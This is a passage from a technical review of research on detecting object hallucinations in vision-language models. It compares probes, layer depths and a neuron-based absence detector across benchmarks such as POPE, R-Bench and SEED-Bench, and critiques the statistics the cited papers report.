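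Ko and colleagues tested the score on LLaVA's own captions. Low evidence picked out the false objects among those the captions mentioned (AUROC 0.883), and high evidence picked out the visible objects among those the captions left out (AUROC 0.890). These results suggest that LLaVA's visual tokens often contain the information needed to reject a false claim. However, LLaVA had come up with these false objects itself, and a user's false claims could be easier or harder to detect. The method also covers only the 1,560 object and scene words that are a single token in LLaVA's vocabulary.

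Taking the highest value matters because most visual tokens have nothing to do with a given object. If a dog affects 2 of 576 visual tokens, averaging shrinks its contribution to 0.3 percent. Ko and colleagues recovered 49.2 percent of the annotated objects with the maximum and 10.2 percent with the average. The objects listed using the average were more often correct (97.6 against 84.8 percent), but there was only about one per image.

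A trained probe can also estimate which objects are in the image. In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) concatenated one token's hidden states from all layers and trained a linear classifier to output a probability for each object category. For a model the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the classifier would have 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 inputs, counting the embedding before the first layer. They trained the probe on image, question and response tokens from LLaVA's descriptions of photographs.

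Tan and colleagues give the example of a photograph that shows a skateboarder and no benches. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the visual tokens, and LLaVA then wrote that there were two benches. They conclude that the error may begin while the model processes the image. If so, a probe for absence would detect little in such cases, because the hidden states already indicate a bench before the text begins.

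This conclusion is uncertain because the labels recorded whether LLaVA's description mentioned an object, not whether the image contained it. The probe therefore learned to predict mentions, and it may have responded to features of a skate park that often lead LLaVA to mention benches. Tan and colleagues show only this one conversation and don't report the probe's accuracy. Because the probe's input combines every layer, the experiment also can't show at what depth the signal appears.

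### From the claimed word to the end of the prompt

There is good evidence that information about the image reaches the end of the prompt through the question's tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that general information about the image moves into these tokens in the lower layers, followed by information relevant to the question. In the middle layers, the combined result moves to the last position.

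Abhinandan and colleagues tested part of this path in Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes/no questions. They blocked the last prompt token's direct attention to either the image or the question in all 36 layers. With the image first, blocking the question lowered accuracy from 58.8 to 53.2 percent, while blocking the image made no difference. With the question first, blocking the question had almost no effect, while blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. In both orders, the last prompt token depended on whichever part came second, where the attention mask allows image and question to combine. The questions were hard for the model, and 58.8 percent accuracy is already close to guessing, so small effects would be easy to miss.

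This makes the claimed word a promising place for a probe. The detector in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* applies a linear classifier there. Most other studies use either the last prompt token or an average over the whole question.

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared several positions on the same questions. They trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Gemma-3-27B and LLaVA-NeXT-13B, using yes/no questions about documents, charts and simple pictures, such as "Is the background black?" The label was the correct answer, which is close to an absence label because "no" means that the image does not fit the description in the question. Each task had about 75,000 to 100,000 training examples, split evenly between yes and no. To avoid easy cases, Kawasaki and colleagues kept only questions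 that the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered wrongly.

At each layer, Kawasaki and colleagues trained four probes, on the average visual token, the average question token, the average of all tokens, and the last token alone. The probes on visual tokens stayed close to 50 percent in most models and tasks. The researchers suggest this is because the image came before the question and because averaging dilutes local detail. The order is enough to explain the result, since the visual tokens cannot reflect a question that comes after them. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, visual tokens can help only if some kinds of image come mostly with one answer.

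Probes on the question tokens did well, often better than the others in the early layers, but their accuracy tended to drop near the final layers. Probes on the last token were inaccurate in the early layers but reached the highest accuracy in most cases. Probes on the average of all tokens varied widely in accuracy, probably because the average mixes useful positions with hundreds of less useful ones. The table compares the best probe on the last token of Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the model's own answers, in percent correct.

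| Task | Model's answers | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68 | 93 |
| Spelling of a word in the image | 54 | 80 |
| Type of document part in a red box | 67 | 93 |
| Comparisons within a chart | 63 | 70 |

A probe could reject false claims in the spelling task without using the image. These claims were misreadings by the 3B model, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian", and many are probably not real words. The chart task gives the smallest gain, and Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that relations between parts of an image are harder to represent in a form a linear probe can read.

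### Predicting a hallucinated answer before it begins

*HALP* (Kogilathota, G and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of positions, covering eight models. It aims to predict, before the model writes anything, whether the answer will contain a hallucination. GPT-4 labeled each finished answer by comparing it with the correct one, and its labels agreed with the consensus of human annotators on 97 percent of a sample of 200. A positive case is therefore a hallucinated answer, not an absent object, so if a user asks about a dog that isn't in the image and the model replies that there is no dog, the case is negative.

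The 10,000 questions come from six existing sets, including 1,230 from POPE and 2,784 from HaloQuest, which contains questions designed to mislead models. About two thirds have yes/no answers. Kogilathota and colleagues extracted three kinds of representation:

- Visual features: the average output of the vision encoder, before it enters the language model.
- The last visual token: its hidden state at five depths in the language model.
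- The last query token: the final position of the question, at the same five depths.

The probes were small neural networks with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, so a linear probe might not work as well. The table gives the AUROCs, with the relative depth of the best result in brackets.

| Model | Visual features | Last visual token, best | Last query token, first readout | Last query token, best |
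|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.72 | 0.93 (1.0) |
| Phi-4-VL | 0.62 | 0.79 (0.5) | 0.86 | 0.93 (0.75) |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 (0.25) | 0.77 | 0.94 (0.5) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 (1.0) | 0.86 | 0.92 (0.75) |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.75) | 0.86 | 0.93 (0.5) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.91 (0.75) |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.93 (0.75) |
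| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.71 (0.5) | 0.67 | 0.67 (first) |

The last query token gave the best result in seven of the eight models. It is clearly better even in Qwen2.5-VL, at 0.92 against 0.79, although the abstract describes that model as one where visual features dominate. The exception is FastVLM, whose AUROC at the last query token falls with depth, from 0.67 to 0.61, and whose best result comes from the last visual token. Kogilathota and colleagues attribute this to the model's architecture, but an error in extracting the hidden states could also explain it, since a model produces its answer from the end of the prompt.

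In models that process the image before the question and use a causal mask, a probe on visual tokens cannot use a comparison between the image and the question, so its AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 must come from the images alone. The six sources contain different kinds of image, and their error rates vary widely. Questions about video sequences led to hallucinations 47 percent of the time on average, compared with 7 percent for questions about attributes. A probe that recognised the kind of image could therefore predict some of the errors.

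The text offers a similar shortcut, and its effect may be large in Llama-3.2. HALP's first readout comes before this model's first cross-attention layer, so the hidden state contains no image information. (Hong and Quan's probe likewise failed to tell a photograph from a black image in the model's first layers.) Yet HALP's probe already had an AUROC of 0.86 there, and the best later layer raised it only to 0.93. Most of the probe's success on Llama-3.2 could therefore come from recognising which questions tend to cause errors. The same may be true of Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4-VL, which also start at 0.86.

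In LLaVA-NeXT and SmolVLM2, the probe scores 0.50 at the first readout, as expected if the final token is the same in every prompt. The scores rise to 0.85 and 0.90 by a quarter of the way through the layers, which shows that useful information has reached that token position, but it could be about the question, the image or both.

Kogilathota and colleagues also report results by type of error. The last query token gave an average AUROC of 0.878 for errors about objects, 0.804 for attributes and 0.708 for relationships. However, the counts for objects and attributes (3,493 and 1,622) are reversed between two of the paper's tables, so the labels on the 0.878 and 0.804 figures may also be reversed.

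### Predicting wrong answers on POPE

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to a claim about an object, asking LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial version. They trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. Wrong answers included both claiming an absent object was there and missing one that was. Probes on the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. Predicting correctness from the models' confidence in their answers gave an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55.

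A probe could achieve some of this by detecting only that the model is about to answer "yes". Suppose again that a model affirms 95 of 100 present objects and 40 of 100 absent ones. It then gives 45 wrong answers, 40 of them "yes", and 155 right answers, 95 of them "yes". A probe that detected only "yes" would have an AUROC of 0.64 for wrong answers. The results for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are much higher, so those probes probably also separated false affirmations from correct ones. This is better evidence for an absence signal than HALP provides.

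These results warrant caution, though. The test set had about 200 questions, and at Qwen2-VL's POPE accuracy of 87.4 percent, only about 25 answers would be wrong. Mann and colleagues describe the split as stratified, not grouped by photograph, so questions about the same photograph may appear in both training and test data. The model may also make more errors on some object names than on others.

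Mann and colleagues also tested whether the model's attention to the image predicts its accuracy. Hiding the 30 percent of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. But how sharply the attention focused on one region barely correlated with whether the answer was right. A neural network trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, well below the best hidden-state probe.

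### Generated tokens

Once the model starts writing, each generated word adds a position that a probe can read. The exact position matters because the hidden state just before "bench" produces that word, while the hidden state at "bench" comes after the model has chosen it and can include that choice.

Wu, Lai and colleagues (*TruthLens*, 2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B write captions for 5,000 photographs. They took final-layer hidden states for the objects named in the captions and fitted a linear discriminant, a weighted sum chosen to separate two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. The discriminant clearly separated real objects from false ones in held-out examples. The probability the model gave the object's name was much less useful for telling them apart.

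Wu and colleagues describe this as a signal that the output layer fails to pass on. A single probability unsurprisingly contains less information than a vector with thousands of entries. The separation may also partly reflect the words' positions, since Hsu and colleagues found that models tend to name false objects later in a caption. Wu and colleagues then retrained the models so that the probability of an otherwise unused token would indicate whether each named object was real. This retraining turns the signal into an output but, unlike a probe, changes the model.

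Generated tokens have further problems when the false claim comes from the user. If the reply begins "The dog is", the hidden states already reflect the model's acceptance of the claim, and a probe may detect that acceptance instead of the dog's absence. If the reply is just "Brown", the object's name never appears. Later words may also depend less on the image. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to visual tokens is strongest for the first few words of a model's written reasoning and then gradually falls. Probing the claimed word or the last prompt token avoids these problems and can also raise a warning before the user sees an answer.

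### How deep the best layer is

The next table compares the depths at which different readings worked best. The labels differ, so the depths describe different signals.

| Study | Target | Position | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | False object in a caption | Any visual token, using the logit lens | 0.69 to 1.0, used as a range |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | Hallucinated answer | Last visual token | 0.25 to 1.0, with little variation |
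| Kogilathota and colleagues | Hallucinated answer | Last query token | 0.5 to 1.0 in seven models |
| Kawasaki and colleagues | Correct answer, yes or no | Last token | Often before the final layer |
| Mann and colleagues | Wrong answer | Answer position | 0.83 (PaliGemma), 0.89 (Qwen2-VL), 0.97 (LLaVA) |
| Wu and colleagues | False object in a caption | Generated object name | 1.0 in the main test |

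*CLOSE* (2026), a method for detecting false objects without labelled examples, worked best at relative depths of 0.38 to 0.61 in four models. So the best layers range from the middle to the end of the model, and are rarely the earliest ones.

Small differences between layers in HALP are weak evidence that one layer is better than another. The models hallucinated on about 11 percent of the questions, so the 2,000 test questions include roughly 200 positive cases. At that sample size, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.015. LLaVA-NeXT scored between 0.903 and 0.905 at half, three quarters and full depth, so none of those layers is meaningfully better than the others. Llama-3.2's drop from 0.926 at half depth to 0.896 at full depth is slightly stronger evidence of a real difference.

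The layers Mann and colleagues recommend are also less certain than they seem. For LLaVA, they suggest starting with layer 31, the last of its 32 layers counting from 0. But in another comparison, a linear probe on the final hidden state had an AUROC of only 0.620, against 0.956 for the best layer. That gap is hard to explain if layer 31 is the best layer. Testing several layers on separate data is safer than adopting the recommended one.

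Mann and colleagues also used ablation to try to show that the model uses the entries its probes rely on. Ablation sets chosen entries of a hidden state to zero or another fixed value and checks whether the answers get worse. In LLaVA's layer 31, removing the five entries with the most weight in the probe lowered accuracy from 54.5 to 52.5 percent, while removing five random entries changed nothing. On questions about identifying objects, accuracy fell from 100 to 91.7 percent. They conclude that LLaVA concentrates this information in a few entries near the end, but the overall drop was only four questions out of 200. A figure caption in the same paper also gives an average accuracy drop of 30.1 percent from removing single entries, which contradicts the finding that removing any one entry made almost no difference.

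When Mann and colleagues removed about half of the entries in one late layer, the accuracy of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL hardly changed. PaliGemma's fell from 97 to 96 percent, which suggests that it can do without many of those entries. The result for Qwen2-VL is harder to interpret because its accuracy started at 55 percent, far below its 87.4 percent on POPE, and rose slightly after the removals. If most of the questions had yes/no answers, its accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

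### Does the comparison happen in the middle layers?

A common explanation for these depths is that information about the image is available early, the model compares it with the text in the middle layers, and the late layers prepare the next word. *CLOSE* offers a version of this explanation for its own results, and so do Kawasaki and colleagues.

How early the signal appears depends on how one reads the hidden states. In *Encoded but Unused*, the logit lens produced "plate", "white" and "round" from the visual tokens of a white plate only from the middle layers onward. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) first passes the visual tokens through a transformation based on attention heads that process written text. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B, this gave an object's name a higher probability in images that contained the object than in random images without it, even at layer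 0. The information was there before the plain logit lens could read it, but because the comparison images were random, the scene may have contributed to the difference, as it can with POPE's random absences.

Several findings suggest that the next stage occurs in the middle layers. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* found that attention to the visual tokens was concentrated there and that the final layers relied mainly on the text. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) found that object names generated by LLaVA attended to the matching region of the image at layer 15 of 32. Kawasaki and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes on the last token in Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose sharply at about layers 12 and 43 of 64 (relative depths of 0.19 and 0.67). The rises came at similar layers in all four tasks.

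Kawasaki and colleagues then retrained different parts of the same model. Training only layers 13 to 43 raised its accuracy on questions about colours and shapes from 68 to 93 percent. Accuracy was 66 percent after training only the lower layers and 69 percent after training only the upper ones. Spelling showed the same pattern with smaller gaps, at 70 percent for the middle layers, 58 for the lower and 54 for the upper. This is stronger evidence for the middle layers than a peak in probe accuracy, because changing those layers changed the model's answers. However, the middle group had 31 layers, compared with 13 in the lower group and 20 in the upper, so some of its advantage may come from having more weights to adjust.

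To study the late stage, Mann and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer's score minus its closest rival's. In LLaVA, this margin rose most in the last two layers. A probe predicted whether the answer would be right with 82.3 percent accuracy at layer 17 and 86.3 percent at layer 29. Much of the information was therefore readable at about half the depth, well before the output layer would have given the right word a clear lead.

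It is not settled whether the last two stages, comparison and then answer, occur in that order. In the text-only study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, agreement with the user became readable well before the difference between right and wrong agreement, which is almost the reverse. A model may form an early tendency to agree and check the claim later, or the order may differ between images and text.

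HALP, Mann and colleagues, and Kawasaki and colleagues each trained probes on a single label, so they could not compare the layers at which different signals appear. A direct test would train two probes at every layer on the same crossed pairs, one for whether the object is absent and one for whether the model will affirm it. If the three-stage explanation is right, the absence probe's accuracy should peak at an earlier layer than the affirmation probe's. On false affirmations, the absence probe's accuracy might then fall in the final layers as the model prepares to output "yes".

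## A detector built from neurons that respond to absent words

*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, by Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), used crossed pairs and labelled words in the question by whether the image supported them. This is close to a probe for falsely claimed objects, but the questions were yes-or-no questions in which the user asserted nothing. The detector reads a small set of neurons at the claimed word rather than whole hidden states.

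### Image pairs that differ in one word

The images follow the design of SVO-Probes, a test of whether models understand verbs. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) described each image with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "girl, sit, grass", and paired it with an image in which one of the three was different. The models of that time accepted too many false descriptions. On another dataset, FOIL, whose false captions contain one wrong noun, the paper's main model accepted 99 percent of the true captions and rejected only 12 percent of the false ones.

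Kim and colleagues found that the changed element was often hard to see in the original pairs, so they put together 600 new pairs with clearer differences. In one pair, a dog lies on a meadow in the first image and on a bed in the second. They asked about both the meadow and the bed for each image, so each pair gives two questions with the answer "yes" and two with the answer "no". The full set, VA-QA (Visual Absence Question Answering), has 2,400 examples.

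Kim and colleagues also wrote a neutral version of each question, such as "What is the dog lying on?" LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 88.6 percent of these correctly, but only about 71.5 percent of the yes/no questions. The 71.5 percent is an average over matching and mismatching questions, though the paper presents it as the accuracy on questions that contain an absent word. LLaVA was right on 95.2 percent of the matching questions and 48.0 percent of the mismatching ones, so it falsely affirmed 52 percent of the mismatches. It could presumably have answered the neutral version of many of these correctly, for example by naming the bed instead of agreeing that the dog was on a meadow.

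### Measuring how a neuron responds to absence

After its attention step, each layer of the language model passes the vector x at every position through a feed-forward network, which handles each position separately. In the gated version that most vision-language models use, neuron i computes

activation = σ(g_i·x) × (u_i·x),

where g_i and u_i are lists of learned weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If the first factor is 1.5 and the second is 0.6, the activation is 0.9. The network multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned output vector, and the layer adds the sum of these vectors to the hidden state. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 11,008 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in total.

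Kim and colleagues recorded every neuron's activation at the changed word, such as "meadow" or "bed", using the last token if the word had several. For each neuron they made one histogram of its activations on present words and another for absent words. They then measured how much the two histograms overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, and subtracted it from 1:

sensitivity = 1 − Σ √(p_k × q_k), summed over all bins k.

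Here p_k is the share of present words whose activation falls in bin k, and q_k is the same share for absent words. Suppose a neuron's histograms have three bins:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present words (p) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Absent words (q) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| √(p × q) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The overlap is 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.64, which gives a sensitivity of 0.36. Identical histograms score 0, and histograms with no bins in common score 1. The score doesn't reflect the direction of the difference, since swapping the first two rows leaves it unchanged. In the examples Kim and colleagues show, absent words produce the higher activations.

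High scores are unlikely to arise by chance. With 300 words of each kind and 50 bins, two samples from the same distribution would differ by about 0.04 on average, and the detector uses only neurons that score above a threshold of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring neurons, which Kim and colleagues call visual absence-aware neurons, are mostly in the middle layers of every model they examined.

*What is Missing?* (2026) found evidence that image classifiers, which have no language component, also contain neurons across their layers that can become active because a particular visual feature is absent. The neurons in LLaVA seem to be more general, responding to a mismatch between the image and many different words. To check this, Kim and colleagues compared activation patterns and found that two different absent words produced more similar patterns than the same word did when it was present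 in one image and absent in another. This result is partly expected, because they had chosen these neurons for responding differently to present and absent words, but it suggests that the neurons respond similarly to many absent words.

The selection has a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues used only questions the model had answered correctly, reasoning that it had understood the image in those cases. On those questions, a neuron that only predicts the model's upcoming answer would get the same score as one that detects absence.

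The selection also unbalances the crossed pairs. LLaVA's accuracies imply that about twice as many present words as absent ones remain, and the remaining absent words are those LLaVA rejects most reliably. If it nearly always rejects a false "bed" but usually accepts a false "meadow", "bed" will appear in the selected data with both labels and "meadow" almost only as present. A neuron that responds to the meaning of "bed" could then gain a little sensitivity even if its response did not depend on the image.

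### The classifier and the answering rule

The classifier's input is the activations of all neurons whose sensitivity exceeds the threshold. If 500 neurons pass, each word becomes a vector of 500 numbers. For each model, Kim and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. A low threshold lets in many uninformative neurons, and a high one leaves too few neurons.

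The paper describes the classifier as linear, but the appendix specifies a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, so the results don't establish that a weighted sum would be enough. The neurons are also nonlinear functions of the hidden state, since each multiplies two quantities computed from it. A linear probe on the same layer's input might do worse, though a probe on a later layer could read what the neurons have added to the hidden state.

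Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on nine tenths of the correctly answered questions and validated it on the rest. Its accuracy on these questions ranged from 97.0 to 98.8 percent across the six models. For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy was 97.6 percent on these questions but 83.5 percent on the VA-QA test, which includes questions the model got wrong.

To answer a yes/no question, the detector checks the question's words and returns "No" if it flags any of them as absent, and "Yes" otherwise. It ignores the model's own answer. A single false alarm turns a correct "Yes" into an error, so the risk of wrongly answering "No" rises with the number of words checked. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of present words, independently of one another, it would answer "No" to 14 percent of the three-word checks where the correct answer was "Yes" (1 − 0.95³).

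### What happens when the neurons change

Kim and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA-1.5 uses these neurons. They took the 100 most sensitive neurons in each of layers 8 to 16 and either set their activations to zero or doubled them at the question's meaningful words. These 900 neurons are 0.26 percent of the model's total and 0.9 percent of those in the nine layers. The table gives the model's own accuracy on VA-QA, in percent.

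| Change | Matching questions | Mismatching questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 48.0 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 96.0 | 41.5 |
| Random neurons set to zero | 95.2 | 48.5 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 95.2 | 50.5 |
| Random neurons doubled | 95.2 | 47.7 |

The percentages are consistent with 600 questions of each kind. If so, zeroing the selected neurons reduced LLaVA's 288 correct rejections by 39, and doubling them added 15. Zeroing and doubling random neurons changed the count by only 3 and 2, respectively. LLaVA seems to use the selected neurons to some extent, but it kept 86 percent of its correct rejections without them, so most of the information must also reach the answer by other routes. Even with these neurons doubled, LLaVA was wrong on almost half of the mismatching questions.

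The result for zeroing could also reflect a general push towards "yes". LLaVA's "no" answers fell by 14 percent on mismatching questions, from 288 to 249, and by 17 percent on matching ones, from 29 to 24. A loss of absence information should affect mainly the mismatching questions, whereas a push towards "yes" would affect both, as happened here. However, the matching questions had too few "no" answers to distinguish the two explanations. Doubling fits the absence explanation better because it added correct rejections without adding wrong ones, but a gain of 15 questions is weak evidence.

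The random control could also be stricter. Absent words strongly activate the selected neurons, but many random neurons are probably already close to zero on those words, so setting the random neurons to zero changes little. A better control would use neurons that are equally active but don't distinguish present from absent words.

Effects of this size are not unusual for so few neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiplied the activations of neurons associated with made-up answers by factors from 0 to 3 in six language models. The tasks were text-only and included questions with false premises. Each increase of 1 in the factor raised compliance by about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, averaged over four kinds of task. In Kim and colleagues' test, correct rejections rose by 9 points as the factor went from 0 to 2, or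 4.5 points per unit.

Removing features can have larger effects, however. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a model on colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Removing a group of features in layers 24 and 25 raised its error rate on these words from 17.5 to 59.2 percent when the word and colour in the previous trial had matched, and from 2.5 to 20.8 percent when they had not. The error rate hardly changed on trials where the word and colour matched. The model evidently depended on that group far more than LLaVA depends on its 900 neurons.

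A false "yes" can also be corrected without strengthening an absence signal. In an example from *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026), a model described a fork that was not in the image because a neuron associated with forks was too active in its representation of the image. Suppressing that neuron made the model correctly answer "no" when asked about a fork. A detector that looks for a mismatch between word and image may miss such errors, because they start from false evidence that the object is present.

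### Results on objects and relations

Kim and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of six models on VA-QA, then applied it to POPE and R-Bench without further training. Wu, Ji and colleagues built R-Bench (*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024) from questions about relations between things in an image, including actions and positions. They found that these questions were harder than questions about objects, with LLaVA-1.5 scoring 71 percent on relations and 78 percent on objects in the same image collection.

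The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from the model alone, then the percentage when the detector's answers replace the model's. "Yes" and "no" are the correct answers to the questions, and each set has equal numbers of both.

| Model | VA-QA, yes | VA-QA, no | VA-QA, all | R-Bench, yes | R-Bench, no | R-Bench, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.2 → 89.5 | 48.0 → 77.5 | 71.6 → 83.5 | 95.7 → 89.8 | 39.3 → 51.7 | 67.6 → 70.8 |
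| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 85.5 → 89.5 | 75.0 → 80.8 | 80.2 → 85.2 | 94.2 → 92.1 | 53.3 → 52.9 | 73.8 → 72.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 92.0 → 83.0 | 57.3 → 83.0 | 74.7 → 83.0 | 93.9 → 83.3 | 50.3 → 66.4 | 72.2 → 74.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.7 → 89.8 | 71.2 → 85.2 | 76.9 → 87.5 | 85.6 → 82.8 | 56.2 → 66.2 | 71.0 → 74.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.3 → 87.6 | 72.7 → 86.7 | 80.0 → 87.1 | 87.9 → 87.0 | 62.5 → 65.8 | 75.3 → 76.5 |
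| Gemma-3-12B | 80.3 → 82.5 | 86.7 → 86.7 | 83.5 → 84.6 | 84.5 → 84.0 | 70.9 → 67.1 | 77.8 → 75.6 |

On VA-QA, overall accuracy rose in all six models, with gains ranging from 1.1 points in Gemma-3 to 11.9 in LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on mismatching questions rose from 48.0 to 77.5 percent, so the detector must have rejected many claims that the model had affirmed and can't be relying only on the model's upcoming answer. On R-Bench, the gains were smaller and there were two losses. Accuracy on "no" questions there fell in LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma-3, although Kim and colleagues write that it improved in every model and dataset.

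On POPE's questions about objects, the detector made the models' answers much more cautious:

| Model | Adversarial, yes | Adversarial, no | Adversarial, all | Popular, all | Random, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.7 → 78.2 | 68.8 → 91.5 | 79.8 → 84.8 | 86.2 → 87.2 | 89.7 → 88.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.8 → 77.5 | 81.9 → 94.0 | 85.3 → 85.7 | 89.5 → 87.2 | 92.5 → 88.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 92.9 → 73.7 | 54.8 → 92.5 | 73.8 → 83.1 | 77.5 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 85.5 |
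| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.7 → 72.4 | 65.2 → 92.3 | 74.9 → 82.4 | 77.4 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.6 → 76.5 | 89.1 → 94.5 | 86.8 → 85.5 | 88.8 → 87.0 | 90.9 → 87.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.1 → 78.0 | 79.3 → 89.9 | 82.2 → 84.0 | 83.8 → 85.1 | 87.1 → 87.1 |

Across POPE and R-Bench, overall accuracy rose in 15 of 24 comparisons, fell in 8 and stayed the same in one. The largest gains were in mPLUG-Owl2 and InstructBLIP, which had accepted many absent objects as present. Qwen2-VL already rejected most absent objects, and its accuracy fell on all three versions of POPE. Half of the questions in these sets have the answer "no". False claims are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so the extra rejections of true claims would do more harm there.

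Some of those rejections may be right, because many of POPE's "yes" labels are wrong or unclear. Neuhaus and Hein report that PaliGemma2-10B, a cautious model, accepted 78.5 percent of the objects labelled present, nearly the same share as LLaVA-1.5's detector. After they corrected the labels and removed the unclear cases, the model scored 88.5 percent on "yes" questions. The detector's score could rise by a similar amount.

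A detector can also gain accuracy just by answering "no" more often, if the model it replaces says "yes" too readily. The index d′ from signal detection theory helps to separate this from a better ability to distinguish true from false claims:

d′ = z(accuracy on "yes" questions) + z(accuracy on "no" questions).

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the scores that determine the answers are normally distributed with equal spread, moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" does not change d′.

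For LLaVA-1.5, the detector raised d′ from 1.61 to 2.01 on VA-QA and from 1.81 to 2.15 on adversarial POPE, so it separated true from false claims better than the model's answers did. On R-Bench, d′ fell from 1.45 to 1.31 even though accuracy rose. Raising the model's threshold for answering "yes" might have improved accuracy as much there. R-Bench d′ also fell for LLaVA-1.6, mPLUG-Owl2 and Gemma-3. Kim and colleagues don't compare the detector with a shifted threshold on the model's own yes/no probabilities, which would have been the most useful baseline.

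The detector may do worse on relations because it checks individual words. If a question asks whether a dog is chasing a cat, both animals may be in the picture, but the cat may be chasing the dog. Single neurons may also be poor indicators of relations. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* studied images of construction sites using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many rarely active features. The best single features for a worker and an excavator had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83, but the best one for whether the two were close together reached only 0.55. A linear readout of the model's internal state could still recover this relation, so the information was present but spread over many features.

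Winoground tests this directly with captions that contain the same words in a different order. Kim and colleagues used part of it, equivalent to 104 yes/no questions. Overall accuracy rose from 54.9 to 62.5 percent in LLaVA-1.5, but only from 64.4 to 65.4 percent in Qwen2-VL, a difference of one question.

### Multiple-choice questions turned into yes/no questions

*SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. Kim and colleagues turned every option into its own yes/no question, such as "Is the man's suit black?" The correct answer to three in four of these questions is "no", so always answering "no" would be 75 percent accurate.

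With the detector, reported overall accuracy rose in all nine categories for three of the four models tested, and in seven for Qwen2-VL. But LLaVA-1.5 with the detector scored between 35 and 70 percent, and in every category it scored below the program that always answers "no". In the most extreme case, InstructBLIP's overall accuracy on questions about text in the image rose from 73.1 to 74.0 percent, while its accuracy on "yes" questions fell from 19.0 to 3.6 percent. Its overall accuracy rose only because there are so many wrong options to reject.

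Here are the separate accuracies for five categories in two models, again before and after the detector replaced the model's answer:

| Category | LLaVA-1.5, yes | LLaVA-1.5, no | Qwen2-VL, yes | Qwen2-VL, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identity | 90.7 → 71.4 | 36.3 → 59.9 | 79.5 → 73.0 | 64.3 → 69.7 |
| Attributes | 96.4 → 86.0 | 37.5 → 54.8 | 89.6 → 82.4 | 71.1 → 77.1 |
| Counting | 95.6 → 68.1 | 31.3 → 52.5 | 87.9 → 80.9 | 48.6 → 47.6 |
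| Spatial relations | 95.3 → 90.4 | 14.0 → 16.1 | 90.4 → 88.7 | 33.1 → 27.6 |
| Text in the image | 97.6 → 84.5 | 22.3 → 41.8 | 85.7 → 75.0 | 65.9 → 80.9 |

Averaging the "yes" and "no" accuracies removes the advantage of saying "no". By that measure, the detector did worse than the model in 22 of the 36 combinations of model and category and practically tied it in one more. LLaVA-1.5 still improved in seven of nine categories, by at most 3.5 points, but mPLUG-Owl2 improved in only one.

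### Attributes and captions

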